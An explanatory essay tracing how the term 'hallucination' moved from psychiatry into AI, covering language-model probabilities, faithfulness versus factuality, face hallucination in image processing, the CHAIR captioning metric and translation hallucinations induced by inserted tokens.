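# The changing meaning of "hallucination" in AI, from image processing and machine translation to chatbots and policy

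## The psychiatric term and the ways to check a model's output

In artificial intelligence, "hallucination" refers to output that lacks a proper basis. Most people now know it as the word for a chatbot's false statements, such as a wrong birthday for a real person. Researchers have also used it for captions that mention objects missing from the photograph, translations unrelated to the original sentence, and even true statements in a summary that do not appear in the original article. The earliest users, who worked on images, used the word for a desirable result. These uses overlap only in part, so a hallucination rate under one definition is a poor guide to the rate under another.

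### The word in psychiatry

The AI term is borrowed from medicine, where a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, such as hearing a voice in a silent room. Foffani (2023), in *To be or not to be hallucinating*, quotes DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which requires the experience to have "the clarity and impact of a true perception" without external stimulation of the relevant sense organ. The manual's definition ordinarily excludes dreams and the images that come with falling asleep or waking up.

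Psychiatrists distinguish hallucination from illusion and delusion. The medical article *Hallucinations* (1908) gives the example of someone who looks down an empty street and hallucinates a black object going past. If a piece of black cloth blows past and the person takes it for a black dog, that is an illusion, because something real set it off. A delusion is a false belief and need not involve the senses. People can also hallucinate without believing what they see. *Hallucinations and related concepts* (Telles-Correia, Moreira and Gonçalves, 2015) mentions a 1799 essay in which Nicolai described visions that he knew were unreal.

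The boundaries are less clear than these examples suggest. Esquirol, the French psychiatrist who introduced the term to psychiatry, thought that a hallucinating patient had no perception at all, only the conviction of having one, and Telles-Correia and colleagues conclude that the concept has been hard to define ever since. The word is looser still in ordinary English. According to Grammarphobia, a blog about English usage, "hallucinate" dates from the sixteenth century, when it meant to be mistaken or misled, and the medical sense of "hallucination" dates from 1646. The chatbot sense happens to be rather close to the sixteenth-century one.

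Why did AI researchers want a psychiatric word? Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, justify it by a likeness. A hallucination feels real to the patient, and hallucinated text reads as fluent and natural and seems to rest on a real context, so that the fault is hard to catch at first glance. It is a fair comparison as far as it goes, but the deceived party has changed. In the clinic it is usually the person who hallucinates; in front of a screen it is the reader. (Some critics prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for a false account that a person produces without intent to deceive.)

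When AI researchers borrowed the term, they also dropped the distinction between hallucination and illusion. A summary that garbles a figure from an article is more like an illusion, such as mistaking a cloth for a dog, because it distorts something that is really there. Ji and colleagues still count it as a hallucination, because their term covers both "intrinsic" cases, which contradict the input, and "extrinsic" ones, which the input neither supports nor contradicts.

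### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software selects one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. If it adds "all", the model then assigns "the" a probability of 0.77. The process continues until the software selects a special token that marks the end of the response.

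*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares choosing the next word to throwing a dart at a line of length 1. The line is divided into pieces, one for each candidate word, and each piece is as long as that word's probability. The dart lands at random, and the word whose piece it hits comes next. With the textbook's numbers, "all" would come up about 44 times in 100. A system can also skip the random choice and always take the most probable word. The probability of a longer passage is found by multiplying the probabilities of its words, so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

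The probabilities come from training. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that followed more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and about 2.53 if it continues with "that". Training lowers the average penalty over the whole text.

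Aboulalaâ's central point is that nothing in that formula refers to the world. If an article in the training text contains a false sentence, the model's penalty is lower when it predicts the false word. Even a well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match observed frequencies, is calibrated on which token comes next rather than on whether an assertion is true. A probability of 0.7 is an estimate that such a token follows such a text seven times in ten.

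Language models often produce true statements because people write down many true things. A model trained on that writing will give "Charles" and then "Darwin" high probabilities after a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. But models learn good grammar this way much more easily than obscure facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that spelling and the pairing of brackets follow consistent patterns, so those errors disappear as models grow, whereas a birthday follows no pattern from which a model could work it out. When the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each date was presumably well-formed. A polished sentence from a human author is at least weak evidence of some care, but a language model writes polished sentences whether or not the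 facts in them are right.

The formula above describes only pretraining, and developers train their models further afterwards. Jurafsky and Martin describe three more stages: training on instructions and responses, training on which of two responses people (or other models) prefer, and training that rewards correct answers where a program can check them, as in mathematics. Preferences are a less reliable guide to truth than these checks. In one preference dataset that they reproduce, the favoured reply to a question about ketchup claims that Americans call all processed, bottled foods "smoothies".

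### Source, reference, faithfulness and factuality

If a reader can't tell from the wording whether an output is true, they have to compare it with something else, called the *reference*. The reference is often the *source*, which is the input that a system has to translate, summarise, describe or answer from, such as an article or an image. It can also be the facts of the world or the model's own earlier statements. For example, a chatbot answering a trivia question has no source document, so a reader has to check its answer against the facts.

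*Faithfulness* is an output's agreement with its source, whether or not the source is true, while *factuality* is its agreement with real-world facts, whatever the source contains. Ji and colleagues adopt this distinction from earlier work on summarisation. They note that other researchers treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two words synonyms.

An example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose an article wrongly states that the *Titanic* sank in April 1913. One system summarises the article and copies the date, while another corrects it to April 1912.

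| Summary | Faithful to the article? | Factually correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "The *Titanic* sank in April 1913." | Yes | No |
| "The *Titanic* sank in April 1912." | No | Yes |

The first summary is untrue because it repeats the article's wrong year, 1913. The second is unfaithful because it gives the correct year, 1912, which isn't in the article. Someone who defines hallucination as a departure from the source will flag only the second summary, while someone who defines it as a false statement will flag only the first. Both are applying their definitions correctly. A model could easily produce either summary, since it can copy 1913 from the article, and 1912 must follow similar words in much of its training text.

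Which summary is better depends on the reader. A newspaper editor would prefer the correct year, 1912. A lawyer summarising a witness's statement needs the date the witness gave, even if it is wrong, and a summary that corrects it without saying so could do harm. A more careful system might write that the article gives 1913 but the correct year is 1912, which would probably satisfy both readers. A strict faithfulness check would still flag the correction, because it comes from outside the article.

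### Four questions for comparing definitions

The choice of reference is the largest difference between definitions of hallucination, but there are others. Four questions bring most of them out:

1. What does the checker compare the output with?
2. Must the output be fluent?
3. Must the output be confident?
4. How severe must the error be?

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every definition assumes some "world" that fixes what is true, usually without spelling it out. In their example, which resembles the *Titanic* one, a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works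 on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues want each evaluator to name the reference used to check the output and to say in advance which reference takes priority when two conflict. This seems right, and it would clear up many disagreements about what counts as a hallucination. But it doesn't tell evaluators which reference to choose, and Liu and colleagues concede that a rule for conflicts may be subjective.

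Ji and colleagues explain the choice of the word "hallucination" by the fluency of the text, yet the definition they treat as standard covers content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and nonsense is not always fluent. *HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark for question answering, has an explicit rule that a clumsy answer with the right content is not a hallucination. A summary that is both wrong and garbled, such as one that repeats "April April April" to the end of the page, is harder to classify, and some researchers would use a different word for it.

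Definitions also differ on whether a hallucination must be confident. OpenAI introduces hallucinations as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true" and a few paragraphs later as "plausible but false statements". The sentence "The *Titanic* may have sunk in 1913" doesn't fit the first definition but arguably fits the second. Under the rules of *HalluScore*, a cautious answer is not a hallucination. Liu and colleagues want checkers to treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as separate claims, and to judge a hedged claim only if it is definite enough to be false, such as "X is 70% likely". The word "confident" also has two meanings, and an answer can be confident in one sense but not the other. It can describe assertive phrasing, which any reader can see, or a high probability on the tokens, which the reader of a chat window normally can't.

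The number of hallucinations a study counts depends on how severe an error must be to qualify. According to Ji and colleagues, most researchers on machine translation reserve "hallucination" for output completely disconnected from the source text. Researchers on summarisation tolerate very little, because a summary is meant to be faithful, while those who build systems for open-ended conversation tolerate more, since they also want the conversation to be engaging. For Liu and colleagues, a single false claim is enough. The annotators of *HalluScore* can mark an answer as free of hallucination even if part of it is inaccurate, and they then record the inaccurate part separately. A page-long summary of a shipping history that is correct except for one wrong year would be a hallucination under the rule of Liu and colleagues, but would come nowhere near counting as one by the usual standard in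 translation.

These questions help to compare the senses of "hallucination", which arose in roughly the following order. The word first referred to a useful technique for adding detail to images. It then came to mean a caption error in which the caption mentions an object that isn't in the image, then a translation unrelated to its source, and then a summary with content that its source does not support. Researchers also extended it to some kinds of repetitive text, and it now mainly means a false statement by a chat assistant.

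## From a method in image processing to an error in image captions

The oldest known use of "hallucination" for a computer program's output is in Tait's *Automatic summarising of English texts*, a Cambridge dissertation of December 1982 about a program that summarised short passages. Tait used the word to criticise an earlier program, FRUMP, which skimmed stories by matching them against patterns it already had. *Topic Identification Techniques for Predictive Language Analysers*, a conference paper by Tait, explains how programs of this kind work. They store a bundle of predictions for each topic and try to determine which bundle a text follows. For example, a story might say that Jack picks a can of tuna off a shelf, puts it in his basket, pays and goes home. In Tait's own program, the word "tuna" brings up the bundles for restaurants, supermarkets and kitchens. The program then drops any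 bundle that has missed more of the text than it has predicted. It drops the restaurant bundle after the story's first sentence and the kitchen bundle after the third, leaving the supermarket bundle.

FRUMP could match a text to a pattern that didn't fit. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, an essay on the history of the word, quotes Tait's name for this, "the hallucination of matches". FRUMP had found in its input "a text which fits its expectations", whatever the input contained. Tait objected most to the lack of any warning, a complaint that could also be made about a chatbot. Tait thought a program that could not process a text would probably do better to produce no analysis at all.

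Three years later Eric Mjolsness, a doctoral student at Caltech, used the same word for something desirable. He defended his thesis, *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, on 2 September 1985, but its title page is dated 1986, and sources give either year. In real fingerprint images, sweat pores leave holes in the ridges, and false bridges join ridges that are separate. Mjolsness wanted to clean up these images with a network of simple on-off units. Each unit switches on or off according to the weighted sum of signals from other units, and the units keep updating until the pattern stops changing. He had to choose the weights so that the network would settle into patterns that look like clean ridges.

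Mjolsness planned to do this in two stages. The first, called "hallucination", was the "production of clean fingerprint-like patterns from random input". In the second, the network would start from a real, noisy print and settle into a clean version of it. Mjolsness got stripes from random input but did not achieve a satisfactory network for whole two-dimensional prints. Because random input has no content to misrepresent, a hallucinated fingerprint could be badly formed but not unfaithful to its input.

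### How a program hallucinates a face

The image-processing sense became well known through Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University. In the technical report *Hallucinating Faces* (1999) and a conference paper of the same name (2000), they set out to enlarge the tiny faces that surveillance cameras record. In their main experiment, the input is 24 pixels wide and 32 high and the output is 96 by 128, so each input pixel becomes sixteen. The input doesn't determine their individual values. If an input pixel has a brightness of 100, all sixteen could be 100, or eight could be 60 and eight 140, since both sets average to 100.

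Ordinary enlargement fills the gap smoothly, which gives a blurred face. Baker and Kanade filled it with detail from other people's faces:

1. They collected sharp photographs of faces seen from the front and marked the eyes and the tip of the nose by hand, so that they could line the faces up.
2. They shrank each photograph repeatedly, averaging every block of four pixels into one, to get a series of coarser versions. They shrank the blurred input in the same way.
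3. For each pixel position in the image to be built, the program compares the input with the coarse versions of the training faces at that position and picks the closest match.
4. It copies the fine changes in brightness at that position from the sharp version of the matching face. Neighbouring positions may draw on different people.
5. It then looks for the sharp image that best agrees with both the input and the copied detail.

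The last step minimises a sum of two penalties:

*a* × Σ(input pixel − average of the output pixels it covers)² + *b* × Σ(brightness change in output − copied brightness change)²

The weights *a* and *b* depend on how much error the researchers assume in the camera and in the copied detail. The first penalty keeps the output close to the input, so shrinking the finished face should give back roughly the original. The second favours a plausible face.

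With around 5,000 training samples, the method almost never did worse than standard smooth enlargement on 100 test faces. It did worse than smooth enlargement on a set of miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, as one would expect, since it adds facial detail to every image.

Baker and Kanade wrote that the additional pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated", meaning all of them, good and bad. They labeled both their best and worst results "Hallucinated" and measured error separately, as the difference in brightness from the original photograph. Asking what share of the output was hallucinated would have made little sense to them, because the program was designed to produce such detail. In later terms, the added detail is extrinsic, and it may or may not match the real person.

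The same paper hints at the later worry. Baker and Kanade acknowledged that enhancement adds no new information, and they noted that features such as eyebrows and lips appeared although the input held little evidence for them. They also expected that someone trying to recognise the person would be "much more confident" with the enlarged image. They counted this as a benefit, but detail taken from other people's photographs is a questionable reason for confidence, and they had not tested whether the viewer would be right more often.

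### The word becomes the name of a fault

By 2015 researchers in computer vision were using "hallucination" for a mistake. Gupta and Malik (2015), in *Visual Semantic Role Labeling*, wanted programs that could find a person in a photograph, name what the person was doing and draw a box around the object involved, such as the book that someone is reading. They used COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined every object belonging to 80 categories and written five captions for each picture. Their best program was often wrong, and they sorted its errors into eight kinds. They called an error a mislocalisation if the box overlapped the right object but fitted it poorly, and "obj hallucination" if the program had detected the object where there was only background. Many of the errors for cutting and hitting were hallucinations.

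Andrej Karpathy, later a founding member of OpenAI, applied the word to text in a blog post the same year. Pearson quotes the linguist Ben Zimmer's summary, in which Karpathy describes models that "hallucinate" plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. This use lies somewhere between the older ones. Karpathy's model was not translating or summarising anything, so its output could not misrepresent a source, and it produced the invented links in the same way as the rest of its text. But a web address is supposed to lead somewhere, so a reader can check it against the world instead of a source text.

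There is little evidence that any of these people got the word from one another. Baker and Kanade's reference list does not include Mjolsness, and Pearson found no direct citation in the 1999 version either. Gupta and Malik took their general method of sorting errors from a 2012 paper on object detectors, but they cite nobody for the word. The captioning paper that made "object hallucination" a standard term, discussed below, cites none of these earlier uses, although its lead authors worked at Berkeley, as Gupta and Malik did, and used the same photographs. Missing citations are weak evidence of independence, since people also pick up words in conversation and at conferences. Still, "hallucination" is an ordinary English word that obviously suits a program that finds things that aren't there, and several people could easily have thought of using it separately.

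Pearson describes two histories of the word, one in work on text and one in work on images. In the first, which begins with Tait, a hallucination is a failure. In the second, which runs from Mjolsness to Baker and Kanade, it is the whole process and its product. (Pearson also uses this history to argue against the suspicion that industry invented the word to suit itself.) The division is useful, but Gupta and Malik don't fit it, because they worked on images and used the word for a failure. Whether a hallucination counts as a failure seems to depend more on the task than on the medium. Baker and Kanade wanted their program to produce more than the input contained, so going beyond the input was a success. Tait, like Gupta and Malik, wanted a program to report what the input contained, so going beyond it was an error. It is also an error in image captioning, where the task is again to report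 what the input contains.

### Measuring hallucinated objects with CHAIR

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, gave this error a measure. They define object hallucination as the mention of an object that is not in the picture, and their metric, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), has two versions:

CHAIR*i* = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

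CHAIR*s* = sentences with a hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

One of the paper's photographs shows a woman with a phone and no bench. A captioning model called Neural Baby Talk produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." This caption mentions three objects: a person (the program treats "woman" as a synonym), a cell phone and a bench. The bench is absent from the photograph, so CHAIR*i* is 1/3, and CHAIR*s* is 1 because the sentence contains at least one hallucination. Another model, TopDown, produced "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which scores 0 on both. For the two captions together, CHAIR*i* is 20% (one of five objects mentioned) and CHAIR*s* is 50% (one of two captions).

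The program recognises only COCO's 80 categories. It turns plurals into singulars, maps synonyms such as "player" to "person", and doesn't count a hot dog as a dog. To decide what is in a picture, it combines the objects that COCO's annotators outlined with those that people mentioned in their captions. The annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, so the outlines alone would make a correct "table" look like a hallucination. Captions alone wouldn't be enough either, because people leave out many things they can see.

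Rohrbach and colleagues then compared models that differed in design and training. Some could attend to particular regions of the image, while others received only a summary of the whole. Most came in two versions, one trained to predict the next word of human captions and the other given further "self-critical" training that directly rewarded high CIDEr scores. CIDEr is a standard measure of how closely a caption resembles human ones.

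| Model | Attends to regions? | CIDEr, word prediction | CHAIR*s*, word prediction | CIDEr, self-critical | CHAIR*s*, self-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | No | 90.8 | 17.7% | 93.0 | 17.7% |
| FC | No | 95.8 | 15.4% | 103.9 | 14.4% |
| Att2In | Yes | 102.0 | 10.8% | 106.7 | 12.2% |
| TopDown | Yes | 107.6 | 8.4% | 117.2 | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | Yes | 113.7 | 8.3% | 120.6 | 10.4% |
| Neural Baby Talk | Yes | 105.1 | 7.4% | – | – |

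Models that attended to regions hallucinated less, though further tests suggested that most of the benefit came from having information about where things are in the image rather than from the attention mechanism. More troublingly, the last two columns show that a model's CIDEr score can improve while its hallucination gets worse. Training TopDown for a better CIDEr score raised that score from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

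The researchers also tried a test set with combinations of objects that had not appeared together in the training data. TopDown's rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3% and FC's from 15.4% to 21.3%. Neural Baby Talk's fell to 6.2%, but its object detector had been trained on those images, so the comparison isn't fair.

### Language habits and misleading scores

Rohrbach and colleagues suspected that models mention absent objects, such as a bench, because of "language priors", expectations about which words go together regardless of the picture. They checked each error against two simpler models. One used only the image to estimate the probability of each object. The other used only the preceding words to rank possible next words, and an error's "language consistency" was 1 divided by the wrong word's rank. For a picture of a plate of broccoli, a captioning model produced "A plate of food with broccoli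 and a fork", although there was no fork. The image model's top predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The language model ranked "fork" first, so the error had a language consistency of 1, the highest possible.

They applied these measures to TopDown and to versions of it with parts removed. The versions that hallucinated more tended to make errors that the language model would have predicted, while those that hallucinated less made errors more in line with the image model. In the FC model, errors early in training resembled the language model's and later ones resembled the image model's, so it seems to have learned to write fluently before learning to use the picture. This correlation across a handful of related models doesn't prove what caused any particular error, but other details also suggest that the preceding words contributed. The most commonly hallucinated object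 in nearly every model was a dining table, often after words such as "sitting" or "top". Hallucinated objects also tended to come late in the sentence, after more words that could suggest them.

One hallucinated object could lead to others. A hallucinated cat, for example, could lead to a hallucinated chair. When the researchers blocked TopDown from naming absent objects, the words after the hallucination differed from those in its normal captions 47.3% of the time.

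Standard caption scores often failed to reflect hallucination. CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE compare a caption with captions written by people, so a caption can score well if most of its words are right. The caption with the nonexistent bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, against 0.54 for the correct one. It also scored higher on SPICE, and only METEOR gave the correct caption a higher score. Across individual captions from the FC model, the absence of hallucination had a correlation of 0.32 with SPICE and about 0.25 with each of the other two scores.

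To test whether CHAIR reflects what people care about in a caption, Rohrbach and colleagues asked workers to rate captions of 500 images on a scale from 1 to 5. CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.282 with the ratings, and adding CHAIR raised it to about 0.32, a real but small gain. CHAIR is better understood as a check for one kind of error than as a measure of caption quality. It ignores omissions, so a model that captioned every photograph "A picture" would get a perfect score.

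CHAIR also doesn't distinguish hallucinations from illusions, as psychiatrists do. When TopDown labeled a black and white animal a cat and it was something else, Rohrbach and colleagues described the cat as hallucinated. A psychiatrist would call that an illusion, since there was an animal to misperceive. Ji and colleagues later divided object hallucinations into intrinsic ones, where the object is wrong or definitely absent, and extrinsic ones, where the image doesn't show whether the object exists, such as when a caption mentions a wallet in someone's closed bag. CHAIR can't separate these cases either, because it counts an object as hallucinated whenever the object isn't on its list for that image.

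### Object hallucination in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use CHAIR, now on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) applies it to 500 random COCO photographs and lets the model write up to 512 tokens about each. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) sets the same limit and asks the model to "describe the image in detail".

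The formulas look the same as in 2018, but the outputs are now longer. Rohrbach's captions were single sentences of about nine words, so the share of sentences with a hallucination was also the share of captions with one. The two shares can differ when a description has several sentences. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* defines CHAIR*s* over sentences, while *Not Blind but Silenced* defines it over whole captions. If each sentence independently had an 8.4% chance of containing a hallucinated object, which was TopDown's rate, a ten-sentence description would have a 1 − 0.916¹⁰, or 58%, chance of containing at least one. A model scored over whole captions could therefore have a far higher CHAIR*s* than a 2018 captioner without making more errors per sentence.

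Developers can also lower the score easily by making the model write shorter descriptions. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore reports recall as well, the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions. A model that avoids hallucinations by describing almost nothing will have low recall.

CHAIR is still limited by its fixed list of objects. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) points out that CHAIR needs a predefined set of object categories to find objects in the text, and *Exploring Causes and Mitigation* still maps every mentioned object to COCO's 80 categories, which don't include mirrors, doors or guitars. If a model mentions a guitar when describing a photograph of an empty room, standard CHAIR doesn't count the error, though it would count an invented chair. This matters more for long descriptions than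 it did for short captions of everyday scenes, because long descriptions can mention many more kinds of object. A low CHAIR score means that a model rarely invents objects on the list, but it is weak evidence about how often the model invents other objects.

Other researchers have dropped the list or widened the definition. *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset for locating hallucinations word by word, has four types. An object hallucination is an object that isn't in the image, an attribute hallucination gives a single object a wrong property (calling a brown shelf white), a relationship hallucination misstates an interaction between two objects, and a scene hallucination misdescribes the setting. If a man in a photograph is holding a pear and the model writes that he is washing it, the sentence contains a relationship hallucination under the *HalLoc* definitions, but CHAIR counts no error because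 the man is in the photograph and pears aren't on the list.

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, by contrast, narrow the word's meaning. They count an object as hallucinated only if it is absent and the model has not mistaken something else for it. When a newer model mentioned a doubtful object, they asked it follow-up questions about the likely spot in the image to find out which had happened. One Gemini model mistook a lamp on a wall for a second gun, which they class as a recognition error. They class a 2017 captioner's mention of a frisbee as a hallucination because there was nothing like one in the image. This in effect restores the distinction between illusion and hallucination.

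The researchers compared nine models released between 2017 and 2025 on 100 COCO photographs and 100 film stills of complicated social situations. The four older models hallucinated significantly more on the film stills. The five newer ones, which include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, hallucinated very little on either set. This is good evidence of progress, and the results on the film stills make it harder to attribute that progress to familiarity with COCO scenes. But the researchers asked the newer models for one sentence and told them to leave out objects that didn't help to explain the scene, which gave the models few chances to invent objects. The result doesn't show how often the same models would do so in a 512-token description. The test also covered only 200 images, because the researchers had to question the models by hand.

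The narrower definition may not matter much to someone reading a caption. Murlidaran and Eckstein scored each description by its similarity to the best human one. Descriptions without identified errors averaged 0.71, those with a hallucination 0.38 and those with a recognition error 0.41. The distinction is more useful to someone trying to fix a model, since misidentifying a lamp and inventing a frisbee probably need different remedies.

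A method that makes a model re-examine magnified parts of an image provides some evidence for that. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the method improved results by 12.2 points on attributes but by only 5.4 on relations. Looking closer can correct a mistake about the colour of a shelf, but it helps less when the model has seen a person clearly and describes walking as running. The paper also uses "hallucination" for false explanations of why a plant has turned brown and for mistakes about history or geography. Checking those requires facts that aren't in the image.

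## Translations unrelated to the source text

The caption with the nonexistent bench was right about the woman and the phone. In machine translation, researchers used "hallucination" for a more drastic failure, in which a whole sentence is unrelated to the source text. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) give an example in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*. The German source says that something can be established only if inspections are thorough. One of their models produced an English sentence that begins "blood alone moves the wheel of history", ends by calling it a privilege to fight, and shares no words with the correct translation.

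Researchers call this a detached hallucination. The reference is the source sentence, so it doesn't matter whether blood really moves the wheel of history.

### Fluent output without the source

A neural translation system works like the language models described earlier, but with an additional input. At each step it calculates

P(next word | words produced so far, source sentence)

Sometimes the source sentence has little influence on these probabilities, but the words already written still influence them strongly. The system therefore keeps producing text that resembles its training data, so the translation reads well.

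Older statistical systems assembled translations from short phrases matched with phrases in the source language. Their grammar tended to break down on unfamiliar material, so readers could see that something was wrong. *Experiments With Machine Translation*, from the GDELT Project, a group that monitors the world's news, describes a neural system that translated text from a language with little training data into a fluent but entirely invented sentence. A Google search for the sentence found nothing, so the system had probably not copied it from a web page. People who need a translation usually can't read the original, so they would have difficulty noticing such an error.

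### Reports of earlier uses

In *HMM Word and Phrase Alignment for Statistical Machine Translation* (2005), Yonggang Deng and William Byrne use "hallucination" for a component of a mathematical model. Some histories of the term report that researchers on statistical translation already used it for a failure in the 2000s, but this claim seems to rest on Deng and Byrne's work and is poorly supported. Their program matches the words in a sentence with those in its existing translation. Some words in a good translation have no counterpart. For example, the Russian for "I am a teacher" is literally "I teacher", which leaves "am a" unmatched.

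To allow for this, the model has a switch, *h*, for every phrase in the translation. The switch is 1 if the phrase comes from a source word and 0 if it comes from an empty "NULL" word. Deng and Byrne call the series of switches the "hallucination sequence". There is nothing wrong with the hallucinated words, which a human translator normally wrote, so they are closer to Baker and Kanade's added pixels than to mistakes.

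Other histories date the modern sense to Google research in 2017. They appear to mean *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018), which described translations "completely untethered from the source material". Later papers usually cite it as Lee and colleagues, after co-author Katherine Lee. Google's website lists it as due to appear at a 2018 conference, so the researchers may well have written it in 2017.

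### Breaking a translation with one extra token

Agarwal and colleagues found that they could produce hallucinations on demand by inserting a single token into the source sentence. They counted the hallucinations with an automatic test based on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

BLEU compares a translation with another version, usually a human one, by counting the runs of one to four words they have in common. If the human version is "The train leaves at noon" and the system writes "The train departs at noon", four of the system's five words match, and so do two of its four pairs of adjacent words, but none of its runs of three do. BLEU multiplies these shares together, so this good translation gets zero unless the researcher applies a correction.

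The researchers therefore used an "adjusted BLEU". According to *Hallucination*, an online summary of the paper, it gives single words a weight of 1.0 and pairs a weight of 0.8, and it ignores longer runs. Putting those weights into the standard formula gives the train sentence a score of

(4/5)^1.0 × (2/4)^0.8 ≈ 0.46

Raunak and colleagues restate the test as an algorithm that takes a translation model, a set of source sentences with human translations, and a list of tokens to insert.

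1. The model translates a source sentence *x*, which gives *y′*.
2. The program calculates the adjusted BLEU of *y′* against the human translation *y*. It continues only if the score is above 0.09, so that sentences the model translates badly anyway drop out.
3. For each token *t* on the list, the program puts *t* at the beginning of *x*, and the model translates the altered sentence, which gives *ỹ*.
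4. If the adjusted BLEU of *ỹ* against *y′* is below 0.01, the program adds *x* to its list of hallucinations.

A score below 0.01 means the two translations have almost nothing in common. For example, two twenty-word translations that shared only two adjacent words would score about 0.0095.

Step 4 compares the new translation with the model's own earlier one, not with the source. This is a sensible shortcut, because one stray word can change the meaning of a sentence but should hardly ever produce a translation with nothing in common with the first. However, the test doesn't show what went wrong. *Hallucination* lists four kinds of output that Agarwal and colleagues found: fluent text unrelated to the source, ungrammatical text that repeats itself, text left largely in the source language, and output that stops almost immediately. Only the first resembles the sentence about blood and history.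 Raunak and colleagues later dropped the last two from their definition.

### What changed the rate

In the original experiments, the researchers inserted common, moderately common and rare tokens, as well as punctuation, at the beginning, at the end, just before the end or somewhere in the middle. With a basic model that always took the most probable next token, they could produce a hallucination from 73% of the sentences in a German–English test set. They could do so for 48% of the sentences when the model used beam search, which keeps several partial translations and chooses among them later.

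These numbers give the share of sentences for which the researchers managed to induce a hallucination, not the share of ordinary translations that are hallucinations. The list had 300 tokens plus punctuation, and each could go in four positions, so each sentence had more than 1,200 chances to fail if the researchers tried every combination.

A larger vocabulary of word pieces also lowered the hallucination rate significantly. The most effective measure was adding an altered copy of every training sentence, which doubled the training data, but this mainly protected the model against the types of token and the positions it had seen in training. A network designed to rule out chaotic behaviour did significantly worse than the basic model, which fits poorly with the researchers' suspicion that instability in the part that writes the translation caused the hallucinations. A small Transformer,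 the design behind today's language models, hallucinated 15% of the time on average. Its ordinary BLEU score was slightly worse than those of the other models, so its lower hallucination rate did not simply reflect better translation.

Shi, Grissom and Trinh (2022), in *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion*, tried the opposite and removed one character or word. They started from sentences whose translations had a BLEU score above 0.5, looked for scores below 0.1 after the deletion, and then read the candidates themselves. When they removed the "M" from "Maternal breastfeeding", their model produced a Chinese phrase about raising funds for United Nations peacekeeping. (They had trained it on UN documents.)

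In one English–Chinese experiment, 14,722 sentences with a missing character yielded 96 candidates. Reading them showed that only 18 were severe errors, and only three of those were unrelated to the source. In the other 78, the model had mistranslated only the damaged word. For example, it translated "heath", which should have been "health", as "ethics".

The 18 severe errors are 0.12% of the 14,722 damaged sentences. But those sentences were made from only 351 originals, so up to 5% of the originals may have led to a severe error. Even 5% is far below 73%, though the models and thresholds also differ. Shi and colleagues generally avoid the word "hallucination" because, they say, researchers use it inconsistently.

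### Memorised sentences

Why should one extra token matter so much? Raunak and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable sentences were those that a model had memorised. They defined the memorisation value of a training sentence as

average score of models trained with the sentence − average score of models trained without it

The score measures how closely a model's translation of a sentence matches the human one. If models trained on a sentence averaged 0.9 and models not trained on it averaged 0.3, the sentence's memorisation value would be 0.6. A sentence that follows familiar patterns would have a value near zero, because a model can translate it without having been trained on it.

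To estimate these values, the researchers trained ten models on different random subsets of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs. They took the 100 sentences with the highest values and another 100 at random from the rest, and ran the algorithm above on both sets with 30 common tokens.

| How they scored translations when estimating memorisation | Memorised: sentences broken | Memorised: total hallucinations | Random: sentences broken | Random: total hallucinations |
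|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of characters (chrF) | 51 | 431 | 1 | 1 |
| Overlap of words (BLEU) | 42 | 180 | 2 | 2 |
| Exact match with the human translation | 8 | 30 | 4 | 5 |

By the first measure, adding a common word at the beginning could make the translation fail for about half of the memorised sentences but only one of the random ones. Each of the 51 sentences failed with an average of eight or nine of the 30 tokens, so these results were not flukes. The gap is much smaller in the last row, but exact match is a crude measure because a nearly perfect translation counts as a complete failure.

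This is strong evidence that memorisation and fragility go together. A natural explanation is that the model has learned a particular translation for a particular sentence and has no general method to use when the sentence changes. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, since sentences that a model has to memorise may be fragile because they are odd in other ways. It also tested sentences from the training data, whereas users' sentences are usually new.

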